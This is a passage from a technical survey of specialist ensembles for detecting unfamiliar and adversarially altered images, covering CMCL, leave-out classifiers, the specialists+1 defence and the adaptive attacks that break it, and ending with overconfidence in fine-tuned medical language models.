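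Neither test includes vMCL, and there is less reason to expect it to pass, because its choice network's weights always sum to one.

Both tests also use the same pair of datasets, and results on house numbers can depend heavily on the network. In *Towards Consistent Predictive Confidence through Fitted Ensembles*, Kardan, Sharma and Stanley (2021) trained two networks of one design on ImageNet and used the pair's confidence to separate ImageNet pictures from house numbers. The AUROC was 37.74%, worse than chance. Two larger networks of the same general type, but with different depths, reached 97.27%. If the choice of network can affect ordinary ensembles that much, one success on house numbers is weak support for a general claim about CMCL or AMCL.

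### One false claim

In a CMCL ensemble with $K = 1$, a picture that belongs to no class will look familiar if even one member gives a high probability to a class it specialises in.

The table compares the predictions of five members over ten classes. Disagreement is the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. It is zero when all members give the same prediction.

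| Ensemble and picture | Members | Highest average probability | Entropy of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMCL, ship | one at 0.97, four uniform | 0.27 | 2.18 | 0.30 |
| CMCL, house number, no false claim | five uniform | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.00 |
| CMCL, house number, one false claim | one at 0.97, four uniform | 0.27 | 2.18 | 0.30 |
| Independent, ship | five at 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
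| Independent, house number, one false claim | one at 0.97, four uniform | 0.27 | 2.18 | 0.30 |

The ship and the falsely claimed house number have identical values under CMCL, and no other score computed from the averaged prediction would differ between them. Recalibration makes the error worse, because the temperature that corrects the underconfidence on ships, raising confidence from 0.27 to 0.97, also raises confidence on the house number to 0.97. AMCL has the same weakness, because its members' probabilities for the ten known classes add up to about 1 in both cases.

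In the independent ensemble, the same confident error by one member gives an ensemble confidence of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for a familiar picture. All five members trained on every class, so one confident member among four unsure ones suggests a problem. In a specialised ensemble, this pattern doesn't suggest a problem, because training is meant to produce it. The independent ensemble's protection can also fail, since the 2017 histograms showed that its members are often confident about house numbers.

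Even rare false claims by single members can therefore add up across an ensemble. Suppose each member falsely claims 5% of unfamiliar pictures, and the members' errors are independent. Then at least one of five members claims $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$ of the pictures, and at least one of ten claims 40%. A histogram for one member could look excellent while the five-member ensemble accepts nearly a quarter of the house numbers. These percentages would be lower if the members tended to claim the same pictures.

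More overlap between specialties restores some protection. With $K = 3$, three of the five members should be confident on a picture of a ship, for an average of 0.62, while a single wrongly confident member still gives an average of 0.27. A threshold between the two would catch the error. However, members that share a specialty may also be wrongly confident on the same inputs, so three airplane specialists are not three independent checks on a picture that looks like an airplane.

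### Leave-out classifiers

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers* (2018), Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues describe an ensemble designed from the start to detect unfamiliar pictures. They divided the training classes at random into five equal groups. Each of the five members learns to classify four groups and to treat the fifth as out-of-distribution. With CIFAR-100, each member classifies 80 classes and holds out 20. Each class is held out from one member, so in MCL terms the overlap is high, at four out of five. No member should be confident on an unfamiliar picture, whereas four should be confident on a familiar one.

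Each member minimises the usual cross-entropy on its own pictures plus a penalty that compares its average entropy on the two kinds of picture:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|X_{\text{in}}|} \sum_{x_i \in X_{\text{in}}} \ln P(y_i \mid x_i) + \beta \max\big(\Delta + \bar{H}_{\text{in}} - \bar{H}_{\text{out}},\; 0\big)$$

$X_{\text{in}}$ contains pictures of the member's own classes. The member's average entropy is $\bar{H}_{\text{in}}$ on these pictures and $\bar{H}_{\text{out}}$ on the held-out pictures. Vyas and colleagues set the margin $\Delta$ to 0.4. If the averages are 0.1 and 0.3, the penalty is 0.2 before weighting, and it falls to zero once the held-out average reaches 0.5.

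This requires much less uncertainty than CMCL does. A uniform prediction over 80 classes has an entropy of 4.38, while a prediction of 0.86 for one class and 0.14 for another has an entropy of 0.40. The loss trains for separation but not calibration, so a member that is completely certain about its own pictures could give a wrong class 0.86 on every held-out picture without penalty.

Vyas and colleagues chose a margin because pushing the entropy on held-out pictures as high as possible led to overfitting. They compared the two versions using CIFAR-100 as the training set and iSUN, a set of scene photographs, as the unfamiliar data. With the margin, the AUROC was 95.69% and the classification accuracy was 80.01%. When they instead maximised the gap between entropy on held-out pictures and entropy on a member's own pictures, the AUROC fell to 88.26% and the accuracy to 72.99%. This is some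 evidence against pushing predictions on held-out pictures all the way to uniform, although the maximised version also pushes entropy on a member's own pictures as low as possible, which CMCL doesn't do.

They also tried a version close to AMCL, in which each member gives all its held-out pictures one extra label. It did far worse, with an AUROC of 68.96%. This result doesn't settle whether the extra class works, for two reasons. The detection score is higher when the top probability is high and the entropy is low, so if it included the extra output, a member that confidently rejected a picture would have made the picture look more familiar. Accuracy on familiar pictures also fell to 54.18%, which suggests that training went wrong in some other way.

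### Scoring a new picture

To classify a picture, the ensemble averages the members' probabilities, with zero for each member's held-out classes. It computes the detection score separately:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Big[ \max_c P_m(c \mid \hat{x}_m; T) - H\big(P_m(\cdot \mid \hat{x}_m; T)\big) \Big]$$

A high score means that the picture looks familiar. The calculation has three steps for each member.

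1. Change every pixel of the picture $x$ by a small step of 0.002 in the direction that lowers the member's entropy. This gives $\hat{x}_m$. The change lowers the entropy of familiar pictures more than that of unfamiliar ones.
2. Divide the member's class scores by a temperature of $T = 1000$ before the softmax.
3. Add the highest probability and subtract the entropy.

Such a high temperature makes every prediction almost uniform, but it preserves differences that an ordinary softmax hides. At $T = 1$, a class score that leads all the others by either 10 or 20 gives a probability near 1. At $T = 1000$, the highest probability rises almost in proportion to the lead. The entropy term hardly matters at that temperature. If one of 80 scores leads the rest by 10, the highest probability rises by about 0.00012 above its uniform value, while the entropy falls by about 0.0000006. Removing the entropy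 term lowered the measured AUROC only from 95.69% to 95.65%.

The small change to the picture (step 1) matters much more. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the ensemble also accepted 22.95% of the iSUN photographs with this step and 53.51% without it. So a large part of the method's success comes from how it processes the members' outputs after training.

### Photographs and noise

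Vyas and colleagues compared their ensemble with ODIN, the leading method at the time, which uses one ordinary network, changes the picture slightly and applies a high temperature to the network's output. The table shows the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted at the same 95% threshold, so lower is better. LSUN is another collection of scenes, and the last column averages results over five random divisions of the classes.

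| Training set and network | Unfamiliar pictures | ODIN | Leave-out, main result | Leave-out, mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | TinyImageNet, resized | 7.50% | 2.93% | 3.95% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | LSUN, resized | 3.80% | 0.77% | 1.30% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | Uniform noise | 0.00% | 2.61% | 14.37% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | TinyImageNet, resized | 44.30% | 20.52% | 26.58% |
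| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | LSUN, resized | 44.00% | 16.23% | 20.22% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | Uniform noise | 0.50% | 79.73% | 38.79% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | TinyImageNet, resized | 55.90% | 24.53% | 29.84% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | LSUN, resized | 56.50% | 16.53% | 22.51% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | Uniform noise | 0.10% | 99.90% | 47.67% |

On photographs, the gain over ODIN is large, and the mean of the five divisions still beats ODIN in all sixteen comparisons. The main results somewhat overstate the gain, since they are better than that mean in all sixteen.

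The method can fail almost completely on noise. The Wide ResNet ensemble accepted 99.9% of noise pictures in the main experiment. The standard deviation across the five divisions was 47 points, so the ensemble must have detected nearly all the noise under some divisions and almost none under others. The AUROC in the main experiment was still 83.44%, so the noise pictures probably scored just above the threshold, higher than the least familiar-looking 5% of real photographs but lower than most of them. The held-out classes are all photographs of objects, and doubt about them carried over to other photographs much more reliably than to noise.

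Two features of the experiment make the comparison with ODIN harder to interpret. First, the ensemble has five networks and ODIN has one, and Vyas and colleagues do not report results for an ordinary five-network ensemble scored the same way. Second, they used iSUN to tune the settings and to choose which version of each member to keep during training. The method therefore used real unfamiliar pictures, and iSUN resembles LSUN, one of the test collections.

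Classification accuracy changed little. With DenseNet, the ensemble's error on CIFAR-100 was 19.9%, compared with 22.27% for one ordinary network, but its error on CIFAR-10 was 5.0%, compared with 4.51%. Five ordinary networks would normally beat one, so holding out classes probably reduces accuracy somewhat.

### Generated and real outliers

Each member learns to give low confidence on its own twenty held-out classes, but the other four members are familiar with those classes. The ensemble therefore never trains on images that should get low confidence from every member, which have to come from outside the dataset.

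*Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2018), also co-written by Kimin Lee and Jinwoo Shin of the CMCL paper, uses artificially generated examples. As Vyas and colleagues describe the method, it trains a single ordinary classifier alongside a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces pictures and a second network tries to tell them from real ones. An extra term in the joint loss pushes the classifier's predictions on generated pictures toward the uniform distribution, the same target CMCL uses for examples not assigned to a member. The generator can also lower this term by producing pictures on which the classifier is already unsure, while the adversarial part keeps its pictures close to real ones. The generator should therefore tend to produce pictures near the edge of the training data, where a tighter boundary is most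 useful.

Vyas and colleagues didn't run this method, but they say that ODIN outperforms it and infer that their own ensemble does too. Diao and colleagues later also tried generated images for FedOV, but dropped them.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2019) uses real pictures from a separate collection instead, and the classifier again learns to give them a uniform prediction. Kardan and colleagues object that using an auxiliary collection to represent unfamiliar data effectively reduces detection to a choice between two classes, familiar and auxiliary, so evaluations depend heavily on which collection the researchers picked.

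A specialised ensemble could use outliers in the same way, by adding a penalty for every member:

$$L_{\text{C}} + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} \sum_{m=1}^{M} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, P_m(y \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{C}}$ is the CMCL loss, $\tilde{x}$ is an outlier and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term. The new term would push the dog specialist towards an uncertain prediction on a picture of a wolf. Lee et al. and Kim et al. trained their ensembles only on the dataset's own classes, so their results don't show how much the term would help.

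The choice of outliers would matter. Hein and colleagues penalised confidence on noise, which hardly changed confidence on CIFAR-100 pictures. An outlier collection without animals would probably do little to lower confidence on pictures of wolves.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports a more recent and less encouraging test of real outliers. His detector, GOEN, measures how far features from two depths of one CIFAR-10 network are from the average features of each class. A small second network, trained on familiar pictures, artificial noise and 5,000 house numbers, turns this distance and two other cues into a score. Ray writes that real outliers are crucial for this step, but the default version had an AUROC of 0.9163 on other house numbers, while a version trained with noise alone had 0.9222. If the two versions differ only in the outliers used for training, as their names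 suggest, training on house numbers didn't help to detect house numbers. The difference is small and comes from one run of each.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Another approach leaves the training unchanged and compares the members' predictions to detect unfamiliar inputs. Members of an ordinary ensemble agree on familiar pictures because they all trained on them. Nothing forces them to agree on pictures far from the training data, so disagreement seems a natural warning sign.

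Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that this intuition fails for large image networks. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine collections of unfamiliar pictures. The table shows the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Score | Mean of nine collections | iNaturalist |
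|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 62.12% | 59.22% |
| Disagreement among five networks | 78.84% | 90.05% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 57.97% | 57.19% |
| Average of the members' entropies | 57.48% | 52.31% |
| Average of the members' energy scores | 43.38% | 40.14% |

Disagreement between members was worse than a single network at detecting unfamiliar pictures. Members can disagree strongly only if they are confident in different answers, and on most unfamiliar pictures each member had low confidence. If all five members give every class the same probability, uncertainty is at its maximum but disagreement is zero. Xia and Bouganis conclude that ensembles still detect unfamiliar pictures better than single networks because members make different detection errors, and averaging their scores cancels some of them. They got the best results from the energy score, which uses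 the size of the class scores before the softmax and so keeps information that the probabilities lose.

Disagreement did best on a collection chosen for pictures that a trained network gets confidently wrong. Plain MCL members are confident even outside their specialties, so they disagree about familiar pictures too, and disagreement is a poor sign that a picture is unfamiliar. With CMCL, the score is higher for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones. In the table of false claims above, disagreement is 0.30 on a ship and zero on a house number that leaves every member unsure, so a filter that rejected pictures with high disagreement would reject the ship first. A specialised ensemble needs a score that measures how many members are confident, such as AMCL's total probability for the ten known classes, but even that can't detect a single false claim when $K = 1$.

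### Gate weights as a warning sign

The gate in a mixture of experts could provide another signal, because it might spread its weight more evenly when no expert suits the input.

Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, using networks that label every pixel of a traffic scene. One expert trained only on urban scenes and another only on highways. A gate then learned from both kinds of scene how to weight the two experts, which stayed fixed. The unfamiliar scenes were a third group, which the researchers classed as ambiguous. The gate's entropy was almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar scenes, which the researchers take to mean that the gate does not detect the shift.

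The weighted prediction was more useful. On the ambiguous scenes, its entropy was better calibrated than the entropy of a plain average of the same two experts on every measure except the largest single calibration gap. These experts had no penalty for confidence outside their specialty, so the result supports vMCL's idea that learned weights can improve on an equal average. But this is a milder test than images of house numbers, for which the gate has no good expert to choose. An ambiguous road scene still contains cars, lanes and trees, which the experts learned to label, and one of the two may suit it quite well.

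Ray tested gate weights on that harder problem in his May 2026 comparison. His mixture has five small experts on top of one shared ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10. He scored each input as one minus its largest gate weight, so an input with evenly spread weights counts as unfamiliar. For the ordinary ensemble of five networks, he used the variance of the members' probabilities, another measure of disagreement. The table gives AUROC values.

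| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 subset | Noise | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate weights, mixture of five experts | 0.7207 | 0.6440 | 0.7488 | 0.7045 |
| Confidence of one network | 0.8593 | 0.8266 | 0.9135 | 0.8665 |
| Disagreement, ensemble of five | 0.8769 | 0.8779 | 0.8934 | 0.8827 |
| Distance to nearest training pictures, one network | 0.8503 | 0.8487 | 0.9911 | 0.8967 |
| GOEN without its compactness penalty, one network | 0.9372 | 0.9079 | 1.0000 | 0.9483 |

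Gate weights had the worst average result of the five scores, well below the plain confidence of a single network. They show how the gate divides weight among the experts, and one expert can get most of the weight for a picture that none of them can classify. Ray doesn't report the confidence of the mixture's own prediction as a score, so the table is evidence against gate weights, not against mixtures. His experts also share almost all their layers, which limits how much they can specialise.

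The single networks may have been at a disadvantage too. The ordinary network was 87.06% accurate on CIFAR-10, about eight points below the 95.34% of the ensemble of five networks with the same design. Averaging usually adds only a few points on this dataset, so training of the single network may have stopped too early. The mixture, at 88.42%, may have the same problem. This makes the exact gaps unreliable, but undertraining does not easily explain a 16-point loss to the confidence of a network with about the same accuracy.

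The two distance-based scores might avoid the problem of the single false claim, because they compare a picture's features with those of the training pictures rather than using the probabilities that make a falsely claimed house number look like a ship. The dog specialist's features for a house number might be far from those of every training dog even when it predicts "dog" at 0.97. GOEN's advantage on house numbers should be given less weight, because GOEN was trained on other pictures from the same collection and the other methods weren't.

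### Unfamiliar classes that resemble familiar ones

Most of these tests use unfamiliar pictures that look quite different from the training data. Ray removed the half of CIFAR-100 that he judged closest to the CIFAR-10 classes, including animals such as bears and foxes. Testing for the wolf problem requires unfamiliar pictures that closely resemble the training data.

Kardan and colleagues devised a setup that closely resembles a specialised ensemble. They trained one group of three networks only on the first half of a dataset's classes and another group only on the second half. They then merged the two groups' outputs and chose the class with the highest probability. In CIFAR-10, this split separates cats from dogs, automobiles from trucks, and deer from horses. A picture of a dog is therefore unfamiliar to the networks that trained on cats, but closely related to pictures they have seen.

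| Dataset | Five networks trained on all classes | Two halves, merged | Two halves, merged fitted ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.65% | 98.27% | 98.70% |
| SVHN | 96.95% | 93.11% | 94.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.10% | 82.39% | 83.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.15% | 60.80% | 62.80% |

On CIFAR-10, merging lowers accuracy by almost eleven points, even though each half has an easier problem than the full dataset. Confident answers from the wrong half must account for most of the loss. Accuracy is still far above the roughly 50% expected if both halves were equally confident, so networks become somewhat less confident on related classes even without a penalty. Each half has five classes and three networks, which probably gives it better features than an MCL member with two classes.

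The last column shows the fitted ensemble, a fix that needs no unfamiliar pictures. It adds networks trained on merged classes and limits each class's probability to the lowest probability that any network gives to a group containing that class. If one network gives "cat" 0.97 but another gives the group "cat or deer" only 0.3, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.3. The probabilities no longer have to sum to one, so the ensemble can give every class a low value. When the networks were trained on handwritten digits and tested on letters, an ordinary ensemble of 50 networks gave more than 95% confidence on 34% of the letters, while the fitted ensemble did so on 15.5% with only 25 networks. The gains on related classes are much smaller, between 0.4 and 2 points.

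To test the leave-out method with related classes, Vyas and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 by hand so that each member's held-out classes were closely related to some of the classes it was trained on. The resulting ensemble did worse than one built from a random division, accepting 40.16% of the iSUN scenes compared with 22.95%, although the harder held-out examples might have been expected to teach a more precise boundary. Scenes don't resemble the CIFAR-100 classes very closely, so this test doesn't show whether the division by hand would do better on related objects.

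One of Xia and Bouganis's test collections contains ImageNet classes that resemble the 200 in their training set but don't overlap them. At the 95% threshold, every score they tried wrongly accepted between 80% and 84% of these pictures. The best ensemble score accepted 80.40%, compared with 82.33% for the entropy of one network, so adding four networks reduced the rate by about two percentage points. The average energy score accepted 80.47% here, compared with 43.38% across all nine collections.

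These were ordinary ensembles, in which any of the five members can lower the ensemble's confidence on a picture of a wolf. In a CMCL or AMCL ensemble with $K = 1$, whether the picture is accepted depends mainly on the dog specialist. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues reported a test on related classes, although CIFAR-100 has pictures of wolves, foxes and buses that are the same size as those in CIFAR-10.

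## Whether specialised ensembles become unsure on adversarial inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a model give a wrong answer. A network that classified a picture as a dog may label the altered version a cat with 99% confidence.

*Robustness to Adversarial Examples Through an Ensemble of Specialists* (Abbasi and Gagné, 2017) claims that an ensemble of specialists can detect adversarially altered pictures. If the members know different subsets of the classes, an altered picture should push them toward different wrong answers. Their joint confidence is then low, and the ensemble can reject the picture. Each specialist trains only on its own classes, as in plain MCL, so no member learns to be unsure, and the method relies entirely on disagreement between confident members.

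### The specialists+1 ensemble

Altered pictures of a given class tend to end up in only a few wrong classes. To find out which, Abbasi and Gagné altered 5,000 training pictures, 500 per class, with a fast standard method called FGS and counted the wrong answers. For each class they then formed two subsets:

1. the classes it is most often confused with, added in order of frequency until they cover at least 80% of the errors
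2. all the remaining classes, including the class itself.

Suppose 50% of the wrong answers on altered images of dogs are "cat", 20% are "horse" and 15% are "deer". The first subset is cat, horse and deer, and the second is dog and the other six classes. Abbasi and Gagné trained one specialist on each subset and added a generalist trained on every class. Each of the $C$ classes gives two subsets, so the ensemble has $M = 2C + 1$ members, or 21 for CIFAR-10. Hinton and colleagues also built specialists from confused classes, but to tell those classes apart.

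The second subset contains whatever the first leaves out, so "cat" appears in exactly one subset of each pair. There are $C$ pairs, so $C$ specialists know cats, and so does the generalist. No class can therefore receive more than $C + 1$ votes, which is 11 of the 21. The ensemble combines its members as follows:

1. Each member votes for its most probable class.
2. If a class receives all $C + 1$ possible votes, the ensemble averages only the members that know that class.
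3. Otherwise it averages all the members.

Only one class can get the generalist's vote, so at most one class can win in step 2. The table shows the result for ten classes if every member assigns a probability of 0.97 to its answer and almost zero to the other classes.

| Picture | Votes for the leading class | Members averaged | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered dog | 11 for "dog" | 11 | 0.97 |
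| Altered dog, one member holds out | 10 for "cat" | 21 | 0.46 |
| Altered dog, no member holds out | 11 for "cat" | 11 | 0.97 |

This rule is another way to handle specialists that are overconfident outside their specialty. On the unaltered dog image, the ten specialists not trained on dogs all give confident wrong answers, but the rule excludes them. It includes them only when the members trained on the leading class disagree, and then they help lower the ensemble's confidence.

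### Detection and its cost

Abbasi and Gagné used three methods to alter 9,943 MNIST digits and 8,152 CIFAR-10 pictures so that they would fool a separate ordinary network. When their specialised ensemble misclassified an altered picture, its confidence was usually below 0.5, lower than that of a single network or five generalists. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble also became less confident about some unaltered pictures that it classified correctly.

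They published these results as curves. *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues, 2020) gives numerical results for a slightly different version, in which the first subset contains the classes with above-average confusion. For altered pictures, the table shows the share that each system misclassified and failed to reject. For unaltered pictures, it shows the share that each system either rejected despite a correct answer or accepted with a wrong one. FGS, targeted FGS, CW and DeepFool are standard methods of altering pictures.

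| Pictures | One network | Five generalists | Specialists+1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGS | 48.21% | 24.02% | 18.58% |
| MNIST, targeted FGS | 28.15% | 18.35% | 18.05% |
| MNIST, CW | 41.5% | 28.5% | 24% |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 88.68% | 72.73% | 54.24% |
| MNIST, unaltered | 0.84% | 1.1% | 0.73% |
| CIFAR-10, FGS | 59.37% | 36.59% | 25.66% |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 12.11% | 18.5% | 21.25% |

The specialists do best in every row except the last, although more than half of the DeepFool digits still got through. They also reject a considerable share of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, because the voting rule rejects a picture if even one of the eleven members disagrees. If each member classified 97% of unaltered pictures correctly and their errors were independent, all eleven would agree on only $0.97^{11} \approx 72\%$ of them. Real members tend to fail on the same hard pictures, so the actual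 rejection rate should be lower than this estimate implies.

The compared ensembles also differ in size, 21 networks versus five. Neither paper tested 21 generalists under the same unanimity rule, so the gain may come from the ensemble's size or that rule rather than from the specialties.

### Why disagreement caps confidence

Abbasi and colleagues prove that when no class wins, the confidence of an ensemble with $M$ members stays below $0.5 + 1/(2M)$, which is 0.524 for 21 members. They assume that every member is overconfident and so gives almost no probability to any class it doesn't vote for.

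A slightly different count gives a tighter cap without that assumption. In the 2020 version, each specialist gives zero probability to classes outside its subset, so only $C + 1$ members can give "cat" any probability. Suppose $m$ of them vote for "cat". Each of these contributes at most 1, and each of the others at most 0.5, because it prefers another class. If "cat" doesn't win, $m$ is at most $C$, so

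$$\bar{p}_{\text{cat}} \le \frac{1}{2C+1}\left(m + \frac{C+1-m}{2}\right) \le \frac{C + \tfrac{1}{2}}{2C+1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

A threshold of 0.5 therefore rejects every picture on which the relevant members disagree, whatever the dataset.

We can't tell from the cap how often altered pictures cause disagreement. To address this, Abbasi and colleagues assume a "black-box" attacker, who doesn't know about the ensemble and alters the picture to fool an ordinary network. If the attacker gets that network to classify a dog as a cat, at least one specialist in the ensemble was trained on dogs but not cats, so it can't answer "cat". They conclude that the members will disagree and no class will win.

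That conclusion doesn't follow from the voting rule. Only the eleven members that can answer "cat" decide whether "cat" wins. If they all answer "cat", the ensemble does too, with high confidence. Separating dogs from cats may even help the attacker, since some of the eleven can't answer "dog", which is the right answer.

Disagreement is still likely when the attacker targets only one model. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a test of four text safety classifiers. When an attack targeted one of them, its answers diverged strongly from those of each of the others. Pairs from the same model family diverged about as much as pairs from different families, so specialised training may not be necessary for this effect.

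*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives the theory behind such a defence. If an altered input has a less than 50% chance of fooling each model, and the models fail nearly independently, the chance that it fools a majority falls exponentially as models are added. It is even less likely to fool all of them. For example, if each of eleven models had an independent 50% chance of answering "cat", all eleven would do so in one of 2,048 attempts on average. This estimate doesn't hold if an attacker can design the input with all eleven models in mind.

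### An attacker who takes the whole ensemble into account

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the specialists+1 ensemble against an attacker who knows its members and its voting rule. They drew 100 random MNIST test digits, kept those the ensemble classified correctly, and chose a wrong class for each at random. For every digit, they found an altered version that the generalist and all the relevant specialists assigned to that class. The ensemble therefore gave the wrong answer with the highest agreement possible. The cap on confidence applies only when the members disagree, so it did not apply to these altered digits.

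The ensemble made the attack somewhat harder. He and colleagues measured the size of a change as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Fooling the ensemble took an average change of 2.50, which is 81.2% more than a single network needed. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, that is about 9% of the full range per pixel, compared with 5% for the single network. He and colleagues call the changes imperceptible.

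When the chosen wrong class was one often confused with the true class, the average change was only 1.86. The subsets were meant to guard against these confusions. Such confusions are easier to produce in an ordinary network too, so this doesn't prove that the subsets made them worse, but the subsets didn't remove the weakness.

He and colleagues didn't test the ensemble on CIFAR-10, because the networks described in the 2017 paper were so inaccurate on that dataset that the ensemble had low confidence even on unaltered images.

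Abbasi and colleagues cited this result in 2020 but didn't repeat the test. Instead, they assumed an attacker who knew the ensemble's design but not its trained weights, and who prepared altered digits on a second specialists+1 ensemble. Their own ensemble rejected 74 of 100 such digits and accepted 26. They note that some of the 26 were distorted enough to mislead a person.

They also report attacks with full access to the ensemble. The success rate was between 13.63% and 45.15% on MNIST, compared with 48.62% to 71.58% for five generalists. But these attacks took only two to ten steps. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) criticises the evaluation of another diverse ensemble for using too few steps, because ten are unlikely to find the strongest alterations. The failure of a weak attack is little evidence for a defence that a stronger attack has already broken, so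 these results don't rebut He and colleagues.

*On Adaptive Attacks* also tested an ensemble much like the specialists. Each member learned a different way to divide all the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. The designers had reported 57% accuracy under attack, but an attack adapted to the ensemble reduced it to less than 5%. The paper leaves open whether the ensemble would do better if it rejected every picture on which its members didn't all agree. The result from He et al. suggests that this wouldn't be enough, at least on MNIST.

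### Newer diverse ensembles

More recent defences have had similar problems. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a system that gives one network each image at several resolutions and combines predictions from many of its layers. Its accuracy was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under a standard set of attacks, but only 11% and 14% under attacks adapted to the system.

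The size of the drop is disputed. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the first version of the evaluation allowed changes up to twenty times the agreed limit. The figures above come from the corrected version. Fort, who helped design the defence, reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger model, which is higher than 14% but less than half the accuracy under the standard attacks.

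Learned weights, as in vMCL, don't solve the problem either if the member with the most weight makes the mistake. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) attacked a mixture of experts for images. The gate remained correct on more than half of the images, but the experts were far more vulnerable.

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a possible counterexample for self-driving cars. Their system uses random numbers to generate new object detectors for every camera frame, and one of its modes uses disagreement between the detectors to recover objects that an attacker has tried to hide. They report that it outperforms five other defences. In their strongest test, the attacker knows everything about the system except the random numbers, so can't prepare a sticker for the exact detectors that will process it. The specialists+1 ensemble has fixed members,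 with no random numbers hidden from the attacker.

Diversity can still make an attacker's task harder. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, counted how many altered versions of a digit an attacker needs for most classifiers in a group to misclassify at least one. The attacker needed more versions against groups with varied architectures and training than against groups that differed only in their starting weights. When the classifiers trained on labels from one shared teacher, the number fell, although each classifier was about as hard to fool as before. But this measures separate classifiers, and an attack on a joint vote needs one picture that fools many members at once.

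Ensemble members that look different may also share weaknesses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured seven safeguards for language models and found no pair whose failures differed measurably more than the failures from two runs of the same attack.

### Disagreement without trained doubt

In the 2017 design, the members disagree only because their confident errors happen to differ, and nothing in the loss keeps those errors different when someone alters the picture. Disagreement therefore helps detect accidental errors and attacks aimed at some other model, but agreement isn't evidence that a picture is genuine if an attacker could have had access to the members.

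*Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) proposes a loss that rewards ensemble members for agreeing on clean images and disagreeing on randomly perturbed ones. The ensemble then rejects an image when agreement is too low. But attackers don't choose perturbations at random, so the members could disagree on almost every random perturbation and still agree on the rare one that an attacker searches for.

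CMCL and AMCL train members to give low confidence to real pictures from other specialties or to reject them, which might make each member harder to fool. But with one specialist per class, an attacker has fewer members to fool. To get a picture of a ship classified as an airplane, the attacker needs the airplane specialist to accept it and the ship specialist to lose confidence. The other three members of a five-member ensemble can keep their confidence low, as they would for a real airplane. In the specialists+1 ensemble, eleven members have to agree. The tests on house numbers can't show which effect is larger, because they used pictures that nobody had altered to fool the members.

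## Whether language models trained as specialists show the same fault

Researchers designed CMCL, vMCL and AMCL for image classifiers that are small by current standards. Many developers now build specialists by fine-tuning copies of a general language model (continuing their training) on fields such as medicine, law or programming. They then add either a router that sends each question to one copy or a vote that combines the copies' answers. A medical model that is confidently wrong about law could spoil such a vote, just as a dog specialist does on a picture of a ship. Some specialised language models are overconfident, but there is little evidence that specialising makes them more overconfident outside their field.

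### What a shared starting point changes

An MCL member usually starts from random weights and may never learn anything about ships. A fine-tuned medical model starts from a general model already trained on text about law, so it has some knowledge outside its specialty.

The possible answers differ too. A dog specialist never trains on "ship" as the right label, so training keeps lowering that label's score. A language model fine-tuned on multiple-choice medical questions trains on each of the letters A to E as the right answer, and it uses the same letters to answer legal questions. No label is missing from its training, so the mechanism that makes MCL members overconfident doesn't directly apply. But fine-tuning still rewards a wide gap between the right letter's score and the others, and nothing in the medical data keeps that gap small on legal questions.

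Developers also seldom train these specialists together. Usually, no rule assigns each example to the model that already does best on it, and the medical model doesn't train on legal questions as examples not assigned to it. A vote among the specialists could also be less reliable because copies of one general model may all have inherited the same error, whereas MCL members with separate specialties spread their wrong answers over different classes.

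### Overconfidence inside the specialty

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compares a general eight-billion-parameter Llama model with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. In one task, the models had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. In the other, they had to decide whether a term in a patient's record was jargon that a layperson wouldn't understand.

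| Model | Choosing the definition | Recognising jargon |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.1% | 58.8% |
| Medical | 74.1% | 53.1% |

The difference on definitions could be chance, since the confidence intervals overlap, but the difference on jargon is too large to be chance. The medical model was also overconfident on both tasks. Its accuracy on its most confident answers was well below its stated confidence, while the general model's confidence was closer to its accuracy.

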